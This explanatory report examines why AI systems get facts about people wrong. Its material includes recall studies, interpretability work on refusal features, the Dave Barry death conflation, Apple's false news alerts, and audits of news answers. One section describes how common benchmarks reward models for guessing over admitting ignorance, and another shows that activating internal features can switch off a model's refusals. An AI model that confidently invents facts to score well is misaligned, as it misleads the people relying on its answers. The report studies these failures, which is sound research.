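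On average, the models recognised 40% of working researchers but only 12% of gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They recognised about 9% of the people credited in the technical document for GPT-5. Nearly every model recognised winners of Nobel Prizes and comparable awards. Li and Shi conclude that models recall people mainly through things with their own names, such as a widely used program or a prize-winning paper. Neither winning an Olympiad medal nor working on a hospital ward for forty years produces such a thing.

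These figures show how often a model knows little about an accomplished person it is asked about. They don't show how often it invents facts, because a model scores zero both when it admits that it doesn't recognise someone and when it writes a fluent biography of the wrong person. Asking the model whether it knows the person doesn't help much. When Li and Shi tried this, the replies reflected a general expectation of who is likely to appear in training text, and were a poor guide to what the model could recall.

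### Why guessing pays

Families use chatbots rather than base models, and chatbot makers try to train them not to invent facts. OpenAI's researchers argue that the industry's standard tests instead encourage guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score is p if it answers and zero if it says "I don't know", so answering is never worse.

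Suppose a test asks for the birthdays of 3,650 strangers and gives one point for each correct answer. A model that guesses every time will score about 10 points and give about 3,640 false birthdays, but it will still rank higher on the leaderboard than a model that always answers "I don't know" and scores zero.

The researchers examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded this way. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks answers from 1 to 10, and the researchers suspect that an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that includes some invented facts.

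Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and announce the penalty in the question. The instructions would set a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For a model that is 60% sure, the sums come out like this:

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
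|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

(The paper itself prints a cost of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Several Indian entrance exams use them, and earlier versions of the American SAT did too. The less familiar part of the proposal is to add them to the tests on which developers already compete, including programming tests. The researchers think a separate test for hallucination would carry too little weight against all the others that reward guessing.

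The grading argument now gets the most emphasis. In 2026 the four researchers had an article forthcoming in *Nature*, and its title, as given in Georgia Tech's notice *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, mentions only grading.

This argument is weaker evidence than the proof, though. It shows that a model built to do well on these tests should guess, but experiments are needed to find out how much of a real chatbot's invention comes from that pressure. In a talk about the OpenAI paper, Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical". Developers can also use private tests with other scoring rules, and the argument doesn't measure how common that is.

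### Can a model simply decline?

The proof is sometimes cited as showing that language models will always hallucinate, but OpenAI's researchers say it applies only to base models. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. In the formula, a model that makes no errors must have a large δ, which measures miscalibration. Nothing prevents later training from producing such a model, and a family that needs an accurate obituary has no reason to want a base model's calibration.

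This reply is correct, so the 20% in the birthday example is not a forecast for any chatbot. But the chatbot now needs some way to tell when to decline. A search tool helps with facts that are online. When the search finds nothing, the chatbot must still either guess or admit ignorance, and guessing still scores higher under the usual grading.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) also warns that a model that declines to answer whenever a name is unfamiliar will decline more often for little-known people. Most obituaries are about such people. A chatbot that refused for this reason would be safe for Calloway's daughter to use, but it would not help her unless she supplied the facts herself.

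*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) proposes that a model make a vaguer statement it can support instead of guessing or refusing to answer. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, whose principles of conversation include saying no more than one has evidence for. For example, a model might write that Kalai is a computer scientist and leave out the birthday. This would suit an obituary better than a refusal, as long as the family noticed what was missing.

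### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

Chatbots decline to answer some questions about unfamiliar people. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, examines how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced. The company's researchers looked for *features*, patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable ideas, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others.

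Researchers first tested the model with an unknown name, Michael Batkin. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, the model wrote "Pickleball". When asked the same thing as a question in a chat, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him. In the chat, a group of "can't answer" features had become active. Surprisingly, these features seem to be on by default for any question in a chat, and the model treats a new name as unfamiliar until something indicates otherwise.

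Michael Jordan's name activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group and let the model answer "Basketball". To test this account, the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features while asking about Batkin. The model stopped refusing and named a sport apparently at random, such as chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words like "Underspecified".

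A familiar name can stop a model from refusing to answer even when it lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that other people wrote. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher, it said it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-answer features. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too.

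This suggests that models may be more likely to invent facts about slightly famous people than about complete strangers. A model may recognise the name of a retired athlete, a local politician or a minor author but have few reliable facts about them. The Brandon Hunter Foundation would fit this pattern, although nobody has traced what happened inside ChatGPT when it wrote about the charity.

The researchers are careful not to claim too much. They had to push the features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, although their account might suggest it would be. They also leave open whether the model is really aware of what it knows or is making a plausible guess from the name.

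The earlier paper *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2025) supports this idea. It identifies internal signals that distinguish people and films a model can recall facts about from those it can't. A later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes the opposite error. When a model was told that it was a preschool student and asked about the square root of 27, it suggested blocks or colouring. The role had strengthened an "I don't know" signal, although the model answered correctly without that role. So these signals can respond to how a user frames a request as well as to what the model can recall.

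Brzezinka (2026) separated familiarity from accuracy more directly in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, using four small Polish models. The test set included 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 with invented names. The models' internal activity before they wrote a word distinguished the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model.

The models' answers were much worse. The largest model gave fully correct answers all five times for 19 of the 42 famous athletes, and the smallest did so for none. More lenient marking, which forgave omissions and answers cut short, raised the figures to 33 and 6. In a typical mistake, a model correctly identified the footballer Robert Lewandowski but credited him with a world championship he never won.

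The models also hardly used the signal. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, 1,680 concerned obscure or invented people, yet Brzezinka found only two refusals in the whole set. These models are far smaller than the ones behind popular chatbots, so the refusal rate probably doesn't apply there. The gap between recognising Lewandowski and getting his medals right is harder to dismiss, because the same gap led to the error about Karpathy's paper.

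### Two men called Dave Barry

A language model can merge facts about two people into one account, an error called conflation, without inventing anything. In a search-based summary, the software finds pages that match the user's words and passes extracts to a language model, which writes a short answer. If two people share a name, the extracts may describe both of them. The model then has to match each extract to the right person, often from passages that do not mention the other one.

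Language models can misinterpret an ambiguous name even without a search. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) found in *To Know or Not To Know?* that models available then chose the right meaning about 85% of the time, and as little as 75% when the question gave few clues. People who type only a name into a search box give almost no clues about whom they mean.

In July 2025, the humour columnist Dave Barry looked himself up on Google, which suggested the question "What happened to Dave Barry?" The AI-written answer correctly showed his photograph and mentioned his Pulitzer Prize, but it said he had died on 20 November 2024. Ground News' *Dave Barry Is Told by AI that He's Dead* quotes him as writing, "I did not pass away last November 20."

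Google had reported the death of another Dave Barry, a political activist from the Dorchester area of Boston, who had died years earlier. His friend Ed Cook wrote in a tribute for the local newspaper that he died "last Nov. 20" of renal failure, after a long illness with cancer. Google's first answer gave the cause as cancer, according to TidBITS's *What Happened to Dave Barry?*. Google's software may have used this tribute, but that is only an inference. If it did, that would explain the wrong year, because a program that read "last Nov. 20" in 2025 and ignored the age of the page would arrive at November 2024.

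Barry then sent Google a correction, saying that he was the humour columnist and was alive. According to PPC Land, the next version dropped accurate details of his career but kept the claim that he had died. A later version replaced his career with the activist's. Barry tried a help chat, explaining that he was alive and was not a political activist in Dorchester. The software prompted him to rephrase his question in "short phrases", and when he did, it returned general help pages.

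After more feedback, the summary described him as alive but gave wrong publication dates for his recent books. When he checked again later, it listed him as dead. On a further check, it listed him as alive, with a note about "some confusion". According to PPC Land, all of this happened within four days.

The middle version is the strangest. Most of it may have been true of the activist, and it would have been a reasonable answer for someone in Dorchester who had lost touch with him. It was false only as an answer about the columnist. Barry's correction may even have helped produce this version, because it indicated that the details did not belong together but not which ones to keep.

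The first version was more likely to fool a reader because some of its details were correct. Someone who knows Barry's column recognises the face, remembers the Pulitzer, and reasonably concludes that the summary is about the right man. A human reporter who gets the prize and the photograph right has probably researched the subject, so the date of death deserves some trust too. In a merged summary, however, the prize and the death can come from unrelated pages, so the accuracy of one is no evidence for the other.

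A quick search may reinforce the error. Cook, who knew the dead man, wrote a sincere tribute, and a reader who searched for "Dave Barry" and "Nov. 20" could find it and take it as confirmation. If the death had been invented, the reader would probably have found no such article.

Mix-ups like this are older than AI summaries. *Why does Google think I'm dead?* (Faber, 2024) describes a Google information box that showed a photograph of the article's living author beside the life of a physicist of the same name, who had died in 2004 at 77. A reader who saw a young face beside those dates might have suspected a mistake. A language model removes that kind of clue when it writes the details into a single paragraph. The confusion doesn't always require a shared name. PPC Land mentions an AI Overview that confused Lily Ray, a search specialist, with her dog. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac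 lost a concert after a Google summary confused him with another man.

When TidBITS asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and You.com the same question about Barry, all five answered correctly, and by then Google's summary was correct too. The writer, Adam Engst, suspected that Google was giving up accuracy for speed, since its summary appeared in about a fifth of a second while the others took 3 to 15 seconds to begin. That is plausible, but Google had also had time to fix this particular answer after Barry's complaints.

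Engst also asked the five systems about "Adam Engst". Perplexity's answer mentioned a Seattle lawyer with the same name. Readers who see a note like this know to check which person each fact is about, but the software can include one only if its search has found both people. If the only Ruth Calloway online is the piano teacher, the pages about "Ruth Calloway" will be consistent with each other but will all describe the wrong woman.

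## Why do summaries go wrong when the model has the source text?

Ruth Calloway's daughter can keep the piano teacher out of the obituary by pasting the family's notes into a chatbot and asking for a draft that uses nothing else. This helps a lot because the notes become part of the text that the model continues. After "She was born in", the year in the notes becomes far more probable than any other, even though Calloway never appeared in the model's training text.

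But the software still writes one token at a time, and nothing forces it to copy the notes exactly or to compare the finished draft with them. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, report that models still frequently add unsupported or contradictory statements when they have the relevant text. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means finding relevant text and passing it to a model before it answers.)

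People make mistakes when they summarise, too. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes the argument that language models have largely solved the task, an argument based partly on studies that found fewer hallucinations in models' summaries than in human-written ones. A relative writing an obituary might well do worse than a chatbot given the same notes.

### How a draft departs from the notes

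Summaries commonly drop qualifiers. Suppose the notes read "Ruth helped four other nurses set up the clinic" and the draft reads "Ruth set up the clinic". The draft describes the same event but gives Ruth credit for the other four nurses' work.

Models can distort a source even when they don't need to save space. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase single sentences, which gave them little reason to shorten anything. One radiology report gave a chronic lung disease as one of the possible explanations for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3, a small model, left out the "possible" and attributed the space to the disease.

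When the models paraphrased scientific findings, 37.5% to 64% of their paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. For two of the models, the share rose to about 75% when they rewrote the findings as newspaper copy. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. A small Claude model had raised the certainty of 20% of medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The same could happen to an obituary that one scraping site rewrites from another.

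Another language model rated certainty in this study. Human judges agreed with each other only weakly (about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement), although the model matched their average rating better than a typical person did. Many individual cases are therefore debatable, but random disagreement wouldn't explain why most of the changes in certainty went in the same direction.

Spoken material may lose even more. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that shortening the transcripts mainly removed conversational expressions of doubt. If Calloway's brother says in a recorded interview, "It was 1962, I think, or maybe the year after", the draft may include only "in 1962".

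A model can also merge sentences about different people. From "Ruth's older sister Joan nursed in Korea during the war. Ruth joined the hospital in 1962", it might produce "After nursing in Korea during the war, Ruth joined the hospital in 1962". Every phrase comes from the notes, but Ruth was a child during the Korean War. Bao and colleagues used some test passages designed to cause this error, which combined facts about two unrelated people in the same profession.

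Sometimes the model fills a gap with something common in its training text. The family's notes read "Ruth met Tom at the hospital, where he worked", and the draft reads "Ruth met Tom, a doctor at the hospital". Tom was a porter, which the family hadn't written down because they all knew it.

Long documents are harder to summarize accurately because one passage may limit or correct another many pages away. If Calloway joins the hospital board on page 3 of a family history and resigns a year later on page 27, a model that misses page 27 may write that she served on the board for the rest of her life. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, found that models' error rates generally rose with the length of the article.

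The most dangerous change for a living person is turning an allegation into a fact. For example, "A former patient alleged that Calloway had lost his file, which she denied" becomes "Calloway lost a patient's file". The model has removed only the attribution to the patient and Calloway's denial, but any newspaper's lawyer would want both kept.

### Apple's false news alerts

In December 2024, some iPhone owners received an alert under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione that week as the suspected killer of the UnitedHealthcare chief executive Brian Thompson. He had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione*, the alert also mentioned a Syrian mother and a police raid in South Korea.

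Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that had just reached the UK, generated the message. When there are several alerts from one app, a language model condenses them into a single message. Apple's *Use notifications on your iPhone or iPad* explains that users can tap a summary to see the full text. An icon marked the message as a summary, but it appeared to come from the BBC's own app.

Other news organisations had the same problem. Willison (2024) noted that a *New York Times* headline about the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu had become "Netanyahu arrested". The BBC complained to Apple in December, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders urged the company to disable the feature, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024).

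On 3 January 2025, the feature announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, when he had won only his semi-final. The final was not until that evening. Within hours, users of the BBC Sport app saw "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish, and the story was apparently about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a Brazilian player. The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* reproduces both alerts. The one about Nadal also mentions Littler, and correctly describes him as yet to play the final. It isn't clear whether Nadal's name came from another alert in the group being summarized or from the model's training.

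Headlines are harder to summarise than they look because an editor has already cut the spare words. A program that shortens a headline further has to remove something that matters, and it can easily drop a word like "warrant" or "semi-final".

Apple did not respond to the BBC's complaint until January, when it promised an update to make clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics replied that a label would not make the summaries accurate enough. Later that month, after the feature also made an error in summarizing *Washington Post* alerts, Apple suspended it for news and entertainment apps. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* called the suspension a rare U-turn. Apple kept the summaries for other apps and showed them in italics.

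News summaries returned in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that users could choose summaries for each category of app and report mistakes, and that summaries appeared in italics with a label naming Apple Intelligence. The news option carried a red warning, which AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* quotes: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." Verifying a summary means opening the story, which the alert is meant to save people from doing. About a month after the full release, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* said that the summaries seemed better and that its writer had seen no reports of new problems.

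Nobody outside Apple can say how often the original feature went wrong. Each phone had its own combination of alerts, so most summaries were probably unique, and Apple did not disclose how many complaints it received. The BBC noted that other items in the January alerts were accurate.

The model's small size may have contributed. Willison understood it to have about 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the models behind popular chatbots have. But size can't be the whole explanation. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's model on 900 ambiguous descriptions of social situations and found that it invented an association in 15% of them, compared with 6% for a Google model a third of the size.

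These inventions often matched stereotypes. A separate test used 70,000 workplace scenarios in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. Apple's model chose one of them 77% of the time, and 67% of those choices matched a gender stereotype. In a made-up example, "The surgeon told the nurse that she was late" becomes "The nurse was late". AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial gender biases* points out that the researchers made the messages ambiguous on purpose, so ordinary messages should produce fewer such errors. But family notes can be just as ambiguous by accident.

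### Overgeneralised science

Science summaries allow a more systematic comparison, because papers usually state carefully whom a finding applies to. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most were based on a set of 200 scientific abstracts, and 600 were based on full medical articles.

The researchers looked for conclusions about a whole category of people or things, conclusions in the present tense, and recommendations. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it contained one of these and the original did not. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option". It left out the doses, the placebo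 and the 26 weeks, and added a judgement about safety.

The researchers also had expert summaries of the 100 full articles, written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The difference in how often broad conclusions appeared was smaller than that ratio suggests. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained one, for example, the models' figure would be about 55%, which is less than three times as high.

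This study's results are much less favorable to the models than the comparisons in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. The human writers were specialists writing for other specialists, and a press office might have done no better than the models. The study also looked for stretched claims, which a count of invented facts could easily miss.

Adding an instruction not to "introduce any inaccuracies" to the request made most of the models worse. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves had one.

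| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Across the abstracts, the instruction to be accurate roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, and nobody knows why. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who try not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested this. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), raises the possibility that models overrate the credibility of sweeping statements. That might explain why models overgeneralise, but not why asking for accuracy made them do it more.

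Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that the study measures wording and does not show that the broader claims were unjustified. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, and readers often want a summary to explain what a finding means. Some of the examples support this objection. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of extra heartbeat, and a model changed this to "does not significantly increase", which many scientists would write themselves.

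Grawitch is right that the study can't separate reasonable inferences from exaggerations, but the objection is weaker for an obituary. A scientist can judge whether a result probably extends to other patients, but nobody can infer from Calloway's opposition to one ward's closure what she thought about the others.

The evidence on newer models is mixed. Grawitch informally tested the study's three prompts on only one paper, the study itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the overgeneralisations did not reliably appear. Belem and colleagues used far more text and found that most of their five models tended towards certainty. But only two of the five date from 2026, most were small, and the test covered only single sentences.

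The two larger studies also had conflicting results on remedies. Belem and colleagues found that instructions to preserve certainty reduced the distortion without ending it, whereas the accuracy instruction had the opposite effect for Peters and Chin-Yee. Peters and Chin-Yee got fewer broad conclusions when they set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to zero. Belem and colleagues found that always taking the likeliest token, which is nearly equivalent, made the distortion worse. Sticking to one company's models is not a safe choice for every task either. The Claude models stayed closest to the abstracts in the earlier study, but the small Claude model in the later one changed the certainty of about 75% of findings when rewriting them as news.

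### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara has tracked models' error rates in summaries since 2023. Its first leaderboard used about 1,000 articles, and by 2025 the best models had similar scores. In late 2025, the company replaced it with a harder test of more than 7,700 articles on subjects including law, medicine, sport and finance. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, and about half are complex texts such as technical manuals.

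Each model receives an article with instructions to summarise it in no more than a fifth of its length, without inferring anything or using outside knowledge. Vectara's own automatic checker then gives the summary a score from 0 to 1. Anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is:

hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 ÷ articles the model agreed to summarise

Vectara doesn't count refusals as errors, but it publishes the share of articles each model answered, so readers can see when a low error rate might come from refusing hard articles.

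At the launch, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so people might have expected them to make fewer mistakes. Their developers have released newer models since, so the percentages are more useful for understanding the test than for judging today's chatbots.

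Vectara attributes the generally higher rates to longer and more difficult articles, but that doesn't explain why a small, fast model beat the reasoning models on the same articles. Reasoning models may do worse because they tend to connect facts, and the instructions forbid inference. If an article says Calloway started work in 1962 and retired in 2002, a model that adds "after 40 years" has the arithmetic right but has broken the rule. It is unknown whether such cases are common enough to account for the difference.

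Summary length could also affect the rate. A summary counts as unfaithful if it contains even one unsupported claim, and a longer summary has more chances to contain one. A model that writes longer summaries can therefore score worse even if its individual claims are no less reliable. Longer articles also allow longer summaries, since the limit is a fifth of the article's length.

Vectara does the scoring and also sells the checker, and it ends its announcement by recommending its products to anyone with a hallucination problem. That is no reason to think the figures are false, but any mistakes the checker makes carry over into the ranking. Tamber and colleagues, whose work describes Vectara's leaderboards, introduced a different automatic judge because existing detectors have limitations.

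### How much depends on harmless additions

A model's hallucination rate also depends on whether additions like "Minnesota" after "Duluth" count. Besides the "benign" and "questionable" labels, Bao and colleagues used "unwanted" for clear hallucinations that aren't benign. These either contradict the passage or are both unsupported by it and false. The researchers labeled each summary by its worst fault, so they could calculate each model's rate in three ways.

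| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted and questionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |

GPT-4o had the lowest rate of the ten models when only unwanted additions were counted, but GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest when all additions were counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fourth to joint seventh on the broader count because 21% of its summaries contained harmless additions but nothing worse. The percentages are high because the researchers chose summaries that automatic checkers disagreed about, so these figures are not estimates for ordinary use.

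Counting only the unwanted additions makes sense for a general reader, since adding "the French capital" to "Paris" does no harm. It works less well for an obituary, because the annotators relied on general knowledge, which doesn't include Tom's job. The family would do better to treat every addition as suspect until somebody confirms it.

### What summaries leave out

None of these rates counts missing facts as errors. A summary that said only "Ruth Calloway was a nurse" would be completely faithful to the notes. Peters and Chin-Yee's method detects some omissions, because dropping "for 26 weeks" changes a claim that remains in the summary, but it would not detect the omission of the whole finding.

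*Not too long do read* (2025) comes closer to measuring omission. It counts the named entities, such as people, places and organisations, in very short summaries of scientific papers, some written by models and some by people. Most of the models named fewer entities relative to the length of the text than people did, although gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, named more. All the models but one also wrote well over the intended length, so lack of space does little to explain the difference.

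This count doesn't measure whether the missing names were important. A science summary may be better without the name of every laboratory, but many people read a death notice for the names, to learn which Calloway has died, who her children are, and where the funeral will be. A draft that replaces the names of nine grandchildren with "a large and loving family" invents nothing, but the grandchildren will notice that their names are missing.

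A model can also omit a detail more often for some groups than for others. AI Forensics had Apple's model summarise 200 generated news stories that mentioned the main person's ethnicity. The summaries kept the ethnicity 53% of the time when the person was white, 64% when the person was Black, and more than 80% when the person was Hispanic or Asian. Leaving out someone's ethnicity is often the right decision, and each of these summaries could be accurate, so an editor would have to compare many of them to see that the model was treating white people as the default.

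## How often are AI summaries of the news and of public facts wrong?

Vectara's error rates are for summaries of an article that the tester gave the model. People who ask a chatbot about the news usually don't give it an article, so it can err by choosing a bad page as well as by misreading a good one. Several audits since October 2025 have tried to measure how often this happens. One found that about 7% of answers failed and another found 45%, and much of that difference comes from what the auditors chose to count.

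### News answers marked by journalists

One of the largest international audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", came from real searches. Journalists at the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one.

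They checked the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the handling of opinion, and called an issue "significant" if it materially affected the answer. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing issues were the most common (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Including minor issues, 81% of the answers had at least one issue.

The often-quoted 45% can include fully accurate answers that lack a link, so it is not the share of answers with false facts. The difference is clearest for Gemini, which had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Most of the gap came from sourcing, where Gemini had a significant issue in 72% of answers. On general factual accuracy, excluding quotations, Gemini did best, with a significant issue in 14% of answers, compared with 20% for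 ChatGPT.

The wording of the questions may have made Gemini's sourcing look worse. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", because the broadcasters wanted to see how the assistants treated their journalism. Gemini often replied with "according to Radio France" or similar, then linked to another outlet or to nothing. The journalists noted this in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The EBU suspects that the request caused this. If so, ordinary users would see it less often. But the request is unlikely to explain why 42% of Gemini's answers had no direct link at all.

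The raters had a stake in the results. Their employers want more control over how AI companies use their work, and one of the criteria concerned opinions that an assistant had wrongly attributed to the rater's own organisation. But a Czech radio journalist is well placed to notice that Perplexity was wrong to call surrogacy illegal in Czechia, where it is unregulated. Staff at each broadcaster also rechecked every significant issue. Inconsistency between the sets of ratings is probably a bigger problem. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% in one set to 67% in another, and with about 120 answers in each, nobody can tell how much of that difference comes from the language, the available news coverage or a stricter newsroom.

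ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all named Francis as the current pope after his death. The Dutch broadcaster NOS got this answer from Gemini and Copilot in the last days of May, more than five weeks after he died. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death, so the software had found the news.

Some questions led to far more problems than others. The table leaves out sourcing problems, so it comes closer to measuring what the answers got wrong.

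| Question | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Is Trump starting a trade war? | 48% |
| How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake? | 47% |
| Why did the US bomb Yemen? | 46% |
| How did Trump calculate the tariffs? | 46% |
| Is Viktor Orbán a dictator? | 40% |
| Is Türkiye in the EU? | 18% |
| Where is Elon Musk from? | 14% |
| How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in? | 9% |

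The answer to the earthquake question is a single number, but a death toll can rise for weeks, so pages from different days give different counts. Some assistants also mentioned an early American estimate of more than 10,000 deaths without explaining that it came from a forecasting model. According to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, the forecast gave only a 35% chance of a toll between 10,000 and 100,000. Reports of one person's death can also change, with later pages correcting the cause of death or funeral date given in earlier ones.

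Of the 1,053 answers that contained a quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it. When the BBC asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. It also supplied two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere.

### Correct answers with weak links

The EBU left out Google's AI Overviews because they seldom appeared for its questions. Oumi, an AI start-up, tested them for the *New York Times* using SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI compiled along with the answers. The test covered 4,326 searches. Oumi ran it in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. One language model judged whether each overview had the right answer. Another, Oumi's own automatic checker, judged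 whether the linked sources supported each claim.

The overviews got 85% of the answers right in October and 91% in February. Over the same period their links got worse. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the linked pages failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers in the first round and 56% in the second. Multiplying these figures together, the share of overviews that were both right and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%. (Oumi's own figure for February is 39%.)

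If the linked source doesn't support a claim, a reader who clicks through can't confirm the claim there, even if it is true, and has to search again or trust the answer.

"Right" here also refers only to the answer to the question, though an overview usually contains several other facts. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview about the former baseball pitcher Dick Drago that gave his correct age at death but the wrong date of death. That overview would have passed a test that asked only how old he was when he died.

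Google said the study had "serious holes". The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) gives the fullest version of the complaint: the benchmark is old and full of errors, its questions are unlike real searches, and Oumi used one AI to grade another.

The answer key contains errors. Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on a corrected version that Google made differ by about three percentage points, but that is not very reassuring when the disputed error rate is only nine percent. The complaint about grading also has some merit. Oumi checked its software by hand and found few mistakes, but it describes a sample of only 25 accurate overviews.

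Google's best objection is that the SimpleQA questions don't represent ordinary searches. The Decoder points out that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed in an earlier screening, so they are harder than most Google searches. The 9% error rate is therefore probably too high for searches in general. It may be closer to the true rate for searches about minor public figures, because SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts.

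The most alarming number in the coverage, Search Engine Land's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, is unreliable. Search Engine Land multiplied the error rate by Google's 5 trillion searches a year, which assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and that every question is as hard as those in SimpleQA. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 for *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, and only 13.7% produced an overview.

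Xu and colleagues also checked the overviews' claims against their sources, within about two months of Oumi's second round. They found that the sources failed to support 11% of 98,020 claims, whereas Oumi had found a third. Of all the claims Xu and colleagues checked, 7.0% were not mentioned on any cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% had cited pages that disagreed with each other.

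Both studies tested the same product, so the gap must come mostly from their methods. Xu and colleagues used popular searches, half of them about sport. They also gave their checker the full text of each cited page, while Oumi used only the passages that Google's links pointed to. A claim supported two paragraphs below the linked passage would therefore fail Oumi's test but pass Xu and colleagues' test. Even the 11% may be too high, because the researchers did not collect pages from Facebook, YouTube and similar sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the figure would drop to about 5.3%.

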